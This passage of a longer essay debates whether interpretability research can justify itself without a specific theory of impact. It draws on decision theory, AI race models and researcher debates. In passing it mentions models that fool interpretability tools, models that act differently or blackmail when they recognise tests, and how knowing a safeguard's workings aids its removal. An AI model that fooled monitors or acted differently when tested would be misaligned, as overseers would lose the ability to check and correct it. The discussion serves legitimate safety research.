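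Other participants offered counterexamples. Researchers who trained a network on moves in the board game Othello found that the network represented the state of the board. As one commenter remembered it, this exploratory work inspired inference-time intervention, a method of steering language models towards truthful answers. Another possible case is ROME, in which researchers traced where a model stores a fact and then edited that fact.

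Work aimed at values can also have uses far from its original purpose. Steering, for instance, is among the methods behind Claude Fable 5's hidden limits. Research on induction heads began with a stated safety problem, but its finding still helped capabilities. The explanation fits the two cases that prompted it, but these counterexamples make it a poor general rule.

Its reasoning also overlooks that one more way to improve capabilities may add little if developers already know many, while a single workable approach to alignment could be enormously valuable. A finding could then help safety more than capabilities, even if ten times as many people used it for capabilities.

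### Why free information cannot hurt a single decision-maker

A defender of premise 5 can appeal to a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. It shows that a rational decision-maker never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before choosing. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out the proof and traces similar arguments back to Frank Ramsey and Janina Hosiasson around 1930.

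Suppose a developer must either release a model or hold it back, and there is a 30 per cent chance that the model is dangerous. Releasing it is worth 10 if it is safe and −30 if it is dangerous, and holding it back is worth 0. Without more information, releasing it has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2, so the developer holds it back.

Now an interpretability team offers a free test that flags 80 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of safe ones. The table shows how much each test result contributes to the expected value of each choice.

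| Choice | No flag | Flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 4.5 | −6.5 | −2 |
| Hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For example, the value in the "no flag" column is 0.7 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.3 × 0.2 × 30 = 4.5. A developer who sees the result can release the model only if there is no flag, for an expected value of 4.5.

In general, let f(j,k) be the entry for choice j and result k. Then

Σₖ maxⱼ f(j,k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j,k)

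The left side is the value of choosing after seeing the result, and the right side is the value of choosing beforehand. The left side is at least as large, because someone who has seen the result can still make the choice they would have made without it.

The theorem assumes that the decision-maker interprets evidence correctly, unlike the navy that trusted the acidity of limes. Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* argues that the theorem may be false even for one person. The theorem also assumes that nobody else acts differently because of the information, so the entries in the table stay the same whether or not the test takes place. This assumption matters more for premise 5. If a rival sees the same research and builds a dangerous model sooner, the entries get worse, and the developer can't restore them by ignoring the result.

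### When everybody learns the same thing

Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, gives an example from a market for corn. Conditions next year have a 0.6 probability of being good. Everyone expects 200 units of corn if they are good and 80 if they are bad. People can trade claims to corn that pay out in only one of the two cases. A claim to one unit costs 0.3 if it pays out in good conditions and 0.5 if it pays out in bad conditions.

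A trader who alone learns that the year will be good can sell 80 worthless bad-year claims for 40 and buy 40 ÷ 0.3 = 133 extra units, ending up with 333 units instead of 200. The information is valuable to that trader but not to the community, because the harvest is still 200 units each. If everyone learns the news, prices change at once and nobody gains.

The prospect of public information can even make everyone worse off before they learn what it is. Suppose one farmer will harvest 100 sacks in a wet year and none in a dry one, and another farmer the reverse. If wet and dry years are equally likely, they can agree to share and be sure of 50 sacks each. But if a perfect forecast will arrive before they can agree, the lucky farmer will have no reason to share. Each then faces an even chance of 100 sacks or none, so farmers who dislike risk would prefer no forecast. Hirshleifer shows that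 a community in this position would pay to keep the information secret.

These results concern people who can only trade what they have. When people can also decide what to produce, public information becomes useful because, for example, farmers can plant the crops that will grow. Interpretability resembles this second case, since developers can use a finding to build safer models. Hirshleifer's work therefore doesn't show that publishing interpretability research is harmful, but it does show that Good's theorem can't prove that publishing is beneficial, and that a company's profit from a finding is a poor measure of the finding's value to everyone else.

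### A race between developers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the danger more directly. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity, so at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

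Suppose there are two such bitter rivals and µ = 2. If neither knows any capabilities, even its own, a slight cut in safety from 1 improves a team's chance of winning just enough to offset the added risk, and both stay fully safe. If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses s = c/2, so weaker teams take greater risks. If both know everything, the leader takes only the precautions that its lead allows. If the leader's capability is 1.5 and its rival's is 1.2, the leader chooses s = 0.3 and runs a 70 per cent risk of disaster.

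Averaging over all possible capabilities gives the overall risk. The formulas give these results for µ = 2:

| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 23% | 67% |

The information in this model is about who is ahead, whereas an interpretability paper mostly explains how AI models work. But the model can still represent several effects of such a paper. If a finding raises every team's capability by the same amount, the gap between them stays the same and so does the risk, although the race may end sooner. If it mainly helps the team behind, the risk rises. In the example, if a finding had raised the weaker rival from 0.7 to 1.2, the leader's risk would have risen from 20 to 70 per cent.

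A finding could also reduce how much speed is lost to precautions. If it halves that loss, the score becomes c − s/2, which has the same effect as doubling µ. For two bitter rivals who know everything, the risk falls from 42 to 23 per cent. This is the best case for premise 5 under competition, because rivals end up safer even if they use the finding purely out of self-interest.

The model leaves out luck, and adding it can reverse the result about information. In the model in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), the weaker side sometimes wins. Rivals who discover that they are far apart compete less, and public information is safer than private information unless small leads almost decide the race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports another result that favours openness, Fudenberg and Koh's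 finding that hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace.

The warning about helping the team behind has more support. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that when rivals are only moderately hostile, the trailing rival does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. However, in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose unsafe development more often. Helping a trailing team catch up might make it more careful, or might make the leader less careful.

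### Curiosity and bottlenecks

In December 2025, after Richard Ngo again defended curiosity as a source of scientific breakthroughs, Wei Dai replied that curiosity had also "got humanity into its current mess". Dai, a researcher known for early work on cryptocurrency, agreed that curiosity often drives important discoveries, but said it had also been the main driver of AI progress until commercial motives took over in recent years. Dai would therefore hesitate to encourage even safety researchers to follow their curiosity, and thought some of Dai's own interests, including cryptocurrency, might have done more harm than good.

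Ngo answered that early AI researchers had tried to understand thinking, and that deep learning advanced when the field stopped trying and pursued measurable results instead. Ngo admitted that it is easy to fit such a story to events afterwards. If this account is right, developers can make rapid progress without understanding, so interpretability may not speed them up much. But deep learning would then also be an example of a technology that brought benefits before people understood it, which is a problem for anyone who relies on premise 1.

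Critics also worry that understanding neural networks helps developers build stronger ones faster. Developers find better designs partly by trial and error. If interpretability lets them rule out 80 of 100 designs without trying them, they can find the next improvement about five times as fast. By the time safety researchers understand the old model better, developers will have replaced it with a stronger one that nobody understands yet.

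Defenders reply that making a model reliable and making it safe often require the same knowledge. A company wants to know why its model gives wrong answers or ignores instructions, and the tools it uses to explain these faults may also help explain dangerous ones. A comment in the discussion *AI arms race* similarly suggests that developers need some kinds of safety to be effective in the real world. In the race model, this would mean that precautions slow developers down less, or even speed them up.

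The reply is strongest for faults that customers notice and dislike. It is weaker for flattery, which may please them, and for hidden motives, since a model that hides its motives may still do its work very well. Knowledge gained to make models safer can also be misused, because people who know how a safeguard works may find it easier to remove.

### Deciding what to publish

The case study on H3 concluded that the harm from making AI more capable is a strong argument against publishing most good interpretability research. But it also said that interpretability is probably crucial for alignment and that secrecy has very serious downsides, and it left open whether publishing is worth the risk.

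According to Chris Olah, Anthropic treats no research area as automatically safe to publish. It weighs the expected safety benefit of each release against the risk of speeding up capabilities, and difficult cases go through a formal review. Olah thought it would be irresponsible to discuss in detail what the company considers safe. This is a reasonable precaution, but outsiders therefore cannot check whether the company weighs the benefits and risks well.

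A developer that withholds a finding from rivals can still use it to train a better model, much as Hirshleifer's trader profits from private news. A publication policy therefore deals with only part of the problem unless the company also limits its own use of the finding.

One commenter on the case study opposed significant barriers to publishing, arguing that interpretability is still reasonably far from being dangerous and that the benefits of a thriving academic field outweigh the harm that secrecy would prevent. The commenter also thought it helps safety when capabilities researchers move into interpretability, and told junior researchers not to worry, because a first project is very unlikely to have much effect either way. These arguments are persuasive for most papers, but less so for the rare finding with a large effect on capabilities, which a review is meant to catch.

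Developers can also attach conditions to the findings they share. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the side that is behind agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Sharing knowledge this way can prevent a race, but only in some circumstances.

### Evidence that a finding favours safety

H3 and inference-time intervention are individual examples, and each side of the debate can keep adding more. If researchers tracked all the interpretability projects from a given year to measure how often they led to practical uses, they could also record whether each use served safety or capabilities, and whether it still worked in larger models.

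They would also have to estimate what would have happened otherwise. For H3, the hybrid built from Gated State Spaces gives a rough estimate, since it shows how well an older design did with the same two attention layers. For safety, they would have to check whether an interpretability tool finds serious faults that methods that take less effort miss, and whether developers then fix those faults or delay the release.

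Time gives a rough way to compare a finding's benefit to safety with its effect on AI capabilities. Suppose a finding raises the share of serious faults that developers catch from 50 to 70 per cent, but also brings dangerous models a month closer. Developers miss 20 fewer faults in every 100, but lose a month of other safety work. The finding favours safety if that month of work would have prevented fewer than 20 misses per 100. If it would have prevented more, the finding did net harm, even though it helped developers catch faults.

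If a finding makes precautions easier, the effects should also be visible, with developers running more safety checks without delaying their models and competitors adopting the same checks voluntarily. Gains in capabilities matter especially while the argument that models pose little risk rests mainly on their limited abilities, as METR's reviewers thought it did for Anthropic's models. A finding that weakens this argument by making models more capable has to improve safety enough to compensate.

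## Whether research can do without a specific theory of impact

If all five premises are true, understanding neural networks will bring large benefits that nobody can name, and these will arrive in time and mostly improve safety. Someone who wants to reduce the risk from AI still can't conclude that interpretability is the best thing to work on, because another project might bring greater benefits. Ngo and his critics argued about this step in August 2023, and some of them did so again in December 2025.

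### An argument that could support anything

Charbel-Raphaël replied that Ngo's comparison with electricity and Galileo "proves too much", meaning that the same reasoning would support conclusions nobody accepts. For example, it would support research into reading tea leaves, since nobody can list the unforeseen uses of that, just as nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before understanding it. Charbel-Raphaël argued that the only way to tell whether research is promising is to examine the particular proposals and their difficulties, and to weigh the likely good against the harm.

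This objection works against the historical examples on their own. But Ngo had also called interpretability the best bet for a principled understanding of deep learning, a claim that nobody would make about tea leaves. Because that claim compares interpretability with other fields, it needs the detailed evidence Charbel-Raphaël was asking for.

Ngo answered that too much of the original post took the form "I don't see how" a technique would help, when nobody sees how to do something until somebody invents a way. He also complained that the post listed alternatives without arguing for them. Many of these were meant to help governments and companies coordinate, and Ngo thought most such research was shallow because it helps people act now without helping them work out how to do better later. Charbel-Raphaël admitted not yet having made the positive case for coordination research.

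Shah also thought that two of the critique's objections were too general. These were that interpretability can improve capabilities and that training a model against an interpretability tool teaches the model to fool the tool. Both apply to any technique for building aligned models, so they give no reason to prefer a different one. Shah suspected that the real aim was a very long pause in AI development. The critique does propose slowing AI down, waiting a couple of decades and then reconsidering, and it concedes that some of its argument applies to alignment research in general.

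Another commenter accused Ngo of a motte and bailey, which means defending an easy claim and then acting as if one had defended a harder one. The easy claim was that it would be great to understand what neural networks are doing. The harder one was that current interpretability research is achieving this in a way that will help safety soon. Ngo replied that people have very different standards for what is useful and what counts as evidence. He thought so many people worked on interpretability mainly because they found no alternative promising, and said he would welcome a solid case for one. The commenter answered that people had been making similar arguments for more than seven years without successes to match the effort.

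This charge is harder to answer, because "understanding" has to mean the same thing in premise 1, about the history of technology, as in premise 3, about interpretability. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought mechanistic interpretability could settle whether a model is deceptive only if researchers could explain almost any randomly chosen part of it. The explanations would have to be good enough that a model built from them would perform as if it had received 90 per cent of the original's training. For a model with a trillion weights, he estimated that the full explanation would run to at least 100 million words, or 200,000 pages. Reading it at two minutes a page, eight hours a day, would take more than two years.

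OpenAI's sparse autoencoder for GPT-4 would score only about 10 per cent on Greenblatt's scale, and that score measures how well the tool copies the model's activity, which is easier than explaining it. However, Greenblatt thought methods that start from a model's overall behaviour and work down could be useful with much less.

Charbel-Raphaël later reviewed the 2023 post and rated how likely its claims still seemed. The claim that it is usually better to do without interpretability had fallen to between 30 and 70 per cent, and the claim that the world was too uncoordinated for public interpretability research had fallen to below 10 per cent. Sparse autoencoders and steering had worked better than expected. Charbel-Raphaël was also more sympathetic to exploratory work that "may offer affordances in the future that we don't know about now", which is close to what Ngo and Shah had defended.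 But Charbel-Raphaël still thought the post was right about priorities, and could not name a mechanistic technique that beat ordinary methods at a practical goal on a realistic task.

### Looking for a theory directly

One commenter accepted Ngo's goal of a principled theory of deep learning but argued that researchers should try to develop one rather than hope that it emerges from interpretability. The commenter's example was the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical account of how extremely wide networks would learn if their internal features hardly changed during training. If it explained 80 per cent of a network's behaviour, interpretability researchers could investigate the remaining 20 per cent. With a provisional theory, they would know which findings to expect and which were anomalies.

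Ngo did not accept that this route was more direct. A theory of deep learning must explain why networks succeed on real-world problems, and he doubted that this kind of mathematics could help much. Earlier learning theory had, if anything, made it harder to predict that deep networks would work. He also thought that interpretability had found phenomena of general importance, such as superposition and induction heads. Another commenter cited a network that learned to represent an Othello board from lists of moves, a result that would surprise most theorists.

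Both sides have since gained some evidence. The theory of wide networks led to μP, which saved a great deal of computing power, while interpretability researchers found that models plan ahead and represent when they are being tested. Someone who cares only about understanding could reasonably support both. But the objection is still a difficulty for the general-science argument, even if Ngo was right about the best route, because that argument is a case for understanding, and a separate argument is needed to show that interpretability is the way to get it.

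### Two-week limits

In 2023 Nanda largely agreed with Ngo's and Shah's replies. By the end of 2025, the Google DeepMind team he leads had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* describes its new approach. For a focused project, the team starts with a theory of impact and picks a goal that would help realise it, such as stopping future models from acting differently when tested. The team can't study future models, so it chooses a proxy task that it can measure on today's models. In this example, the proxy task is to suppress a current model's recognition that it is being tested.

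The team still lets curiosity guide some projects, within limits. It advises researchers to start in a "robustly useful setting", one that looks valuable from several points of view, such as studying why real models deceive people or how reasoning models reach their answers. They should explore for a fixed period, ideally two weeks, and then look for a proxy task that confirms what they have found. If they can't find one, they may extend the period once before moving on.

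One project the team supervised shows how this can work. Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin compared a reasoning model, trained to think at length before answering, with the original model it was made from. The two models' predictions differed most at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model went back to reconsider. Given the word "Wait", the original model was fairly good at reconsidering too. The researchers guessed that reasoning training had mostly taught the model when to reconsider. To check this, they had the original model write the answers and used the reasoning model only to decide when to reconsider. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. They thought of this test only after noticing the pattern.

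The value of a two-week limit depends on whether valuable ideas look more promising than others by then. Suppose that one idea in 20 is valuable and that following an idea to the end takes 26 weeks. A researcher who never stops early finishes two ideas a year and finds 0.1 valuable ones. Now suppose the researcher continues after two weeks only if there is a promising sign, which appears for 80 per cent of valuable ideas and 20 per cent of the rest. An average idea then takes about 7.5 weeks, so the researcher tries about seven a year and finds 0.28 valuable ones. But if the sign appears for only 20 per cent of valuable ideas too, the researcher finds 0.08 a year, fewer than without the check.

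Defenders of open-ended research often believe that the greatest discoveries look unpromising for a long time. If so, the time limit would discard the ideas that matter most. The team says this "might be true" and accepts that basic science may have heavier tails, meaning that more of its value comes from rare, very large successes. Its members disagree about how much weight this deserves, but they agree that some of the field should do curiosity-driven work.

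The team still thinks the next researcher deciding what to work on should be more pragmatic. It expects too many interpretability researchers to choose open-ended science, because that work appeals to the sort of people who enter the field. It also wants research to be useful within about ten years, and would want frequent checks even if AGI were 20 years away, because it believes most long-term progress consists of shorter steps.

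The team's own main example suggests that curiosity deserves a little more credit. The work that made Claude Sonnet 4.5 less aware of being tested began when Anthropic's researchers wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Several of their steering vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it more likely to blackmail people, so they had to keep experimenting to find out why. Jack Lindsey, who leads the group, finds objective tasks useful for checking a final result but not much help before then. Members of his group spent a month or two on the vague question of what a chatbot's "assistant" character is before they had anything to measure.

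The DeepMind team thinks this freedom is justified for Lindsey's group, which has excellent judgement and early access to models nobody else has examined. Most researchers have neither, so they are more likely to spend months on work that produces nothing useful. This is sensible, but it means the value of exploration depends on who is exploring and what they can study.

### Newton and Darwin

In a December 2025 comment replying to the DeepMind team, Ngo asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict how their theories would change the world, before inventing them and while considering only plans that might work within ten years. He thought that a theory of impact is nearly impossible to identify in advance for the most important breakthroughs, and that looking for one steers people away from important science.

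The example of Newton shows that a funder who demanded a specific theory of impact would have turned down some of the best research in history, but not how the funder should have recognised it. Newton also spent years on alchemy, and a funder who asked for no theory of impact would have had no reason to prefer his physics.

Shah objected that Ngo was writing as if everyone agreed that small improvements could not reduce the risk much. Shah thinks they can, because the vast majority of progress in the world comes from small improvements. Ngo then distinguished between work meant to influence politicians, engineering that makes models somewhat more aligned, and science that might reveal something fundamental about intelligence. He wanted more of the science. Shah pointed out that Ngo's "engineering" included much of what most people would call science.

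They still disagreed about harm. Ngo said that mechanistic interpretability and agent foundations, the mathematical study of goal-directed systems, were about the only parts of AI safety that seemed robustly good to him. He was unsure whether most of the others helped at all, and thought engineering could easily do damage. Shah agreed that engineering might do damage, but expected it to reduce the risk substantially on balance.

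This concedes more to theories of impact than it may seem. Ngo needs some idea of how each kind of research affects the world to say that one is robustly good and another is not. His idea is roughly that people with principled knowledge can tell in advance whether a solution will work, whereas people without it have to be lucky. This is a loose theory of impact, and critics can dispute it. For example, the work on induction heads was principled and still helped somebody design a more capable language model.

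### Full understanding and its sceptics

Leo Gao gives the most ambitious reply to the DeepMind team. In *An ambitious vision for interpretability*, he argues for trying to understand neural networks fully, because full understanding would help researchers debug them and remain useful when models change. He admits full understanding might be impossible, but says the point of research is "to make big bets with big payoffs".

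Gao proposes ways to test whether research is making progress. To test an explanation of a feature, researchers would use it to predict when the feature should be active, replace the real values in the model with the predicted ones, and check whether the model still works. For a circuit, they can disable or scramble everything outside it and check whether the behaviour remains. Every current technique scores zero on the strictest of these tests, so researchers have to use weaker ones and tighten them over time. This creates an incentive problem, because a result that passes a stricter test may look no more impressive than last year's. Gao wants the field to value rigour more.

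The DeepMind team would judge ambitious work by whether it helps with practical tasks, which Gao's tests do not measure. Each standard can mislead. A researcher could explain a small model perfectly and learn nothing useful. But if interpretability has to beat simpler methods on every task, researchers will drop projects that teach them about a model without improving a score. The DeepMind team partly addresses this second problem by accepting correct predictions as a proxy task. For example, a researcher who thinks confusion causes a bad behaviour can predict which small change to the prompt will stop it.

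Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, doubts that the bet is worth making. In 2021 he left interpretability out of a list of important safety problems, and he regarded the DeepMind team's disappointment as entirely foreseeable. In a 2025 article quoted in *SAE vs. RepE*, he and Laura Hiscott describe the returns after a decade of substantial effort as "roughly nonexistent". They prefer representation engineering, which studies patterns of activity across many neurons rather than individual neurons and circuits.

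A decade without a major benefit should lower anyone's confidence that a field is fertile, but how much depends on how often they expected such benefits. Suppose someone gives even odds that a field is fertile, and thinks a fertile field has a 15 per cent chance each year of producing a major benefit. After ten years without one, the chance that the field is fertile falls to about 16 per cent. If the yearly chance is only 5 per cent, it falls to about 37 per cent. Someone who expects breakthroughs to be rare therefore has less reason to give up, but should also think a breakthrough less likely to come in time if they need results soon.

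Hendrycks and Hiscott also wrote before Anthropic steered Sonnet 4.5 during its safety tests. Whether the steering counts against their argument depends partly on how interpretability is defined. The DeepMind team classes it as a use of a model's internals rather than as interpretability, because the researchers were controlling the model more than explaining it. Steering is the kind of work Hendrycks prefers, so its success supports looking inside models but gives little support to the detailed study of circuits.

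Shah's idea of affordances, or new things researchers become able to do, falls between Gao's and Hendrycks's positions. For example, researchers might be able to check automatically which topics a model is considering when it answers a question. Two AI systems debating in front of a human judge could then criticise each other's hidden reasoning as well as stated arguments. Shah still preferred some projects to others. In 2023 he had lost some enthusiasm for working out circuits by hand, because those projects reused familiar techniques and did little to extend what researchers could do. He also liked practical tasks, since a researcher who has misunderstood a model will usually fail at them.

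A commenter on Gao's essay thinks full understanding is unattainable but still wants ambitious projects to continue, because they seem especially likely to provide new affordances. So someone can support much of the same research while rejecting its stated goal.

### Robots in a maze

Some experimental evidence suggests that aiming at a goal can get in the way of reaching it. In 2011 the computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley published a study in which simulated robots, each controlled by a small neural network, had to find their way through a maze. A program tested a population of networks, kept the better ones, altered them at random and repeated the process.

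In one version, "better" meant finishing closer to the goal. In the other, called novelty search, it meant finishing somewhere new, and the program ignored the goal except to notice when a robot reached it. It measured novelty as the average distance to the k nearest places where other robots had finished:

novelty = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ)/k

With k = 3, for example, a robot that finished 1, 2 and 3 metres from its nearest neighbours would score 2.

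| Maze | Search for the goal | Search for novelty |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | Solved in 40 of 40 runs | Solved in 40 of 40 runs, about three times as fast |
| Hard | Solved in 3 of 40 runs | Solved in 39 of 40 runs |

In the hard maze, the robots had to move away from the goal before they could reach it. A program that rewarded closeness kept robots that drove into a dead end near the goal and discarded those that had started on the right path. Novelty search, which rewarded reaching new places, soon ran out of them in the dead ends, so it went on to explore the rest of the maze.

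Lehman and Stanley later argued in a book that the lesson applies to science and other ambitious pursuits. If safe AI depends on discoveries that look irrelevant to it, researchers who judge every project by how much it seems to contribute to safety could get stuck like the robots.

The result depends on the maze, though. When Lehman and Stanley removed part of the hard maze's outer wall, robots could wander into empty space and always find somewhere new. Novelty search then succeeded only a handful of times in a hundred runs, and searching for the goal did about as badly. In open ground with no walls, heading for the goal is far better. A robot crossing a field of 100 by 100 squares needs at most 198 moves if it always moves towards the goal. Trying the squares in random order would take about 5,000 attempts on average, or about 500,000 in a field ten times as long and wide.

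Science has far more room for fruitless exploration than a maze does, since there is no limit to the new facts that someone could learn about a neural network. Each attempt also takes much longer. Novelty search tried tens of thousands of simulated robots to solve the hard maze, whereas a researcher may finish a few dozen projects in a career.

The experimenters also gave novelty search more guidance than its name suggests. They counted a robot as new if it finished in a new place, and place is what matters for getting through a maze. If they had rewarded unusual wheel speeds, the robots might have found new ways to spin without leaving the first corridor. The program also checked whether each robot had reached the goal. These two choices resemble the DeepMind team's advice to explore in a useful setting and then look for a test. Although the experiment is good evidence against judging every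 step by its distance from the goal, it therefore does little to support exploring without any idea of what matters.

### A targeted project and an exploratory one

An exploratory project that will probably fail can still be a better choice than a targeted one if its possible benefit is large enough. Suppose a targeted project has a 60 per cent chance of producing its planned benefit, worth 10 units of safety, and an exploratory project has a 2 per cent chance of producing an unforeseen benefit worth 500. The targeted project has an expected value of 6 units, and the exploratory project has an expected value of 10.

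But targeted projects have unforeseen benefits too. Aslan and colleagues found that medical grants from targeted calls produced unexpected results at least as often as the other grants they followed. Even if the targeted project has only a quarter of the exploratory project's chance of the large unforeseen benefit, that adds 0.5 per cent of 500, or 2.5, and brings its total to 8.5.

Deadlines reduce these values. The table assumes that planned benefits take a median of 2 years to arrive and unforeseen ones 10.2 years. The 10.2-year median is the figure given earlier for the case where research becomes five times faster but adoption does not speed up. The delays have the same spread as before.

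| Deadline | Targeted, planned benefit only | Targeted, including unforeseen benefits | Exploratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 | 8.5 | 10.0 |
| 15 years | 6.0 | 7.8 | 7.1 |
| 5 years | 5.4 | 5.8 | 1.5 |
| 3 years | 4.3 | 4.4 | 0.4 |

With 15 years available, exploration yields more than the targeted project's planned benefit but less than its planned and unexpected benefits combined. With five years or less, exploration yields far less than the targeted project. If adoption also became five times faster, the five-year figures would be close to those in the 15-year row.

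The chance of harm also matters. Suppose there is no deadline, but one in ten of the large unforeseen results does as much harm as the others do good. The exploratory project's value falls from 10 to 8. The targeted project's value falls by less, also to 8, because only its unforeseen part is at risk. If a quarter of the large results are harmful, exploration is worth 5 and the targeted project 7.25. If Ngo could show that principled research is robustly good, as he believes, that would make a real difference to this comparison.

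Finally, other people may already be exploring. If n other teams each have an independent 2 per cent chance of making the same discovery, one more team helps only when all the others miss it. Its value is then

500 × 0.02 × 0.98ⁿ

With 8 other teams this comes to about 8.5, the same as the targeted project, but it falls to 6.0 with 25 teams and 3.6 with 50. Teams that look in different places duplicate less of each other's work, so explorers have a good reason to avoid fashionable topics. Targeted teams can duplicate one another too, so a crowded practical problem loses value in the same way.

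In 2023, Charbel-Raphaël offered some evidence that interpretability was crowded. Of the 16 research projects at the end of one AI safety training programme, 14 were about interpretability, and interpretability hackathons drew about three times as many participants as other hackathons. The person who ran the programme replied that the projects were meant to teach engineering skills, and that students chose interpretability partly because they had spent time around people doing interesting work on it. The figures therefore reflect beginners' preferences more than how the whole field divides its effort.

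Crowding can also favour exploration. If nearly everyone is working on practical tasks, the first person to explore has the full 2 per cent chance of finding something that others would miss. Potts similarly argues that people who would rather improve models now and wait for deeper theories should still hope that somebody else is trying to develop those theories.

In general, with N for the value of planned benefits and U for that of unforeseen ones, exploration is the better choice only if

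U(exploratory) − U(targeted) > N(targeted) − N(exploratory)

Without a deadline, harm or crowding, the left side in the example is 10 − 2.5 = 7.5, which is the amount that counts in exploration's favour, and the right side is 6. The margin is small, since both sides would equal 6 if the rare benefit were worth 400 instead of 500. Anyone relying on this comparison therefore needs to estimate the size of an unforeseen benefit to within about 20 per cent, which premise 2 makes very hard.

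### Several loose theories

A researcher can have several theories of impact rather than one detailed plan or no plan. Nanda's preference for having several makes sense if they are independent. A plan with five steps, each 80 per cent likely to work, has about a 33 per cent chance of success, while three independent ways of being useful, each with a 20 per cent chance, give a 49 per cent chance that at least one works.

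The three ways may not be independent, though. If auditing models, correcting them during training and helping rival companies trust each other all require researchers to label features correctly, failing at that could defeat all three. Charbel-Raphaël objected instead that interpretability tries to serve too many goals at once, and that someone who wants companies to coordinate, for example, should work on coordination. Comparing interpretability with more specialized work is a fair way to judge each theory separately, but research that serves three goals half as well as specialized work could still be worth more than research that serves only one.

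A researcher can use a loose theory of impact to choose a topic without predicting the result. Someone studying how models represent tests needs only some reason to think that the subject matters and that somebody could use the findings before it is too late. They do not need to know whether the work will lead to a better audit, a new training method or a warning that current tests are unreliable. The case for studying how models represent the names of chess openings is much weaker, although that work might also prove useful.

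The modest conclusion, that unforeseen benefits have some value, still holds despite all this. The stronger one, that they make up a large part of interpretability's value, may hold too. The strongest, that they are enough by themselves to justify interpretability, doesn't follow even if all five premises are true, because none of them is about the alternatives.

Ngo can repair the argument by adding that interpretability offers more principled understanding than other fields and is less likely to do harm. But those additions are themselves loose theories of impact, so he would no longer be arguing that research can do without one. The DeepMind team also wants some people to do open-ended research, so in practice it and Ngo mostly disagree about what the next researcher should do. That depends partly on how many people are already trying to reverse-engineer networks completely, which the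 team says is "pretty hard to tell".
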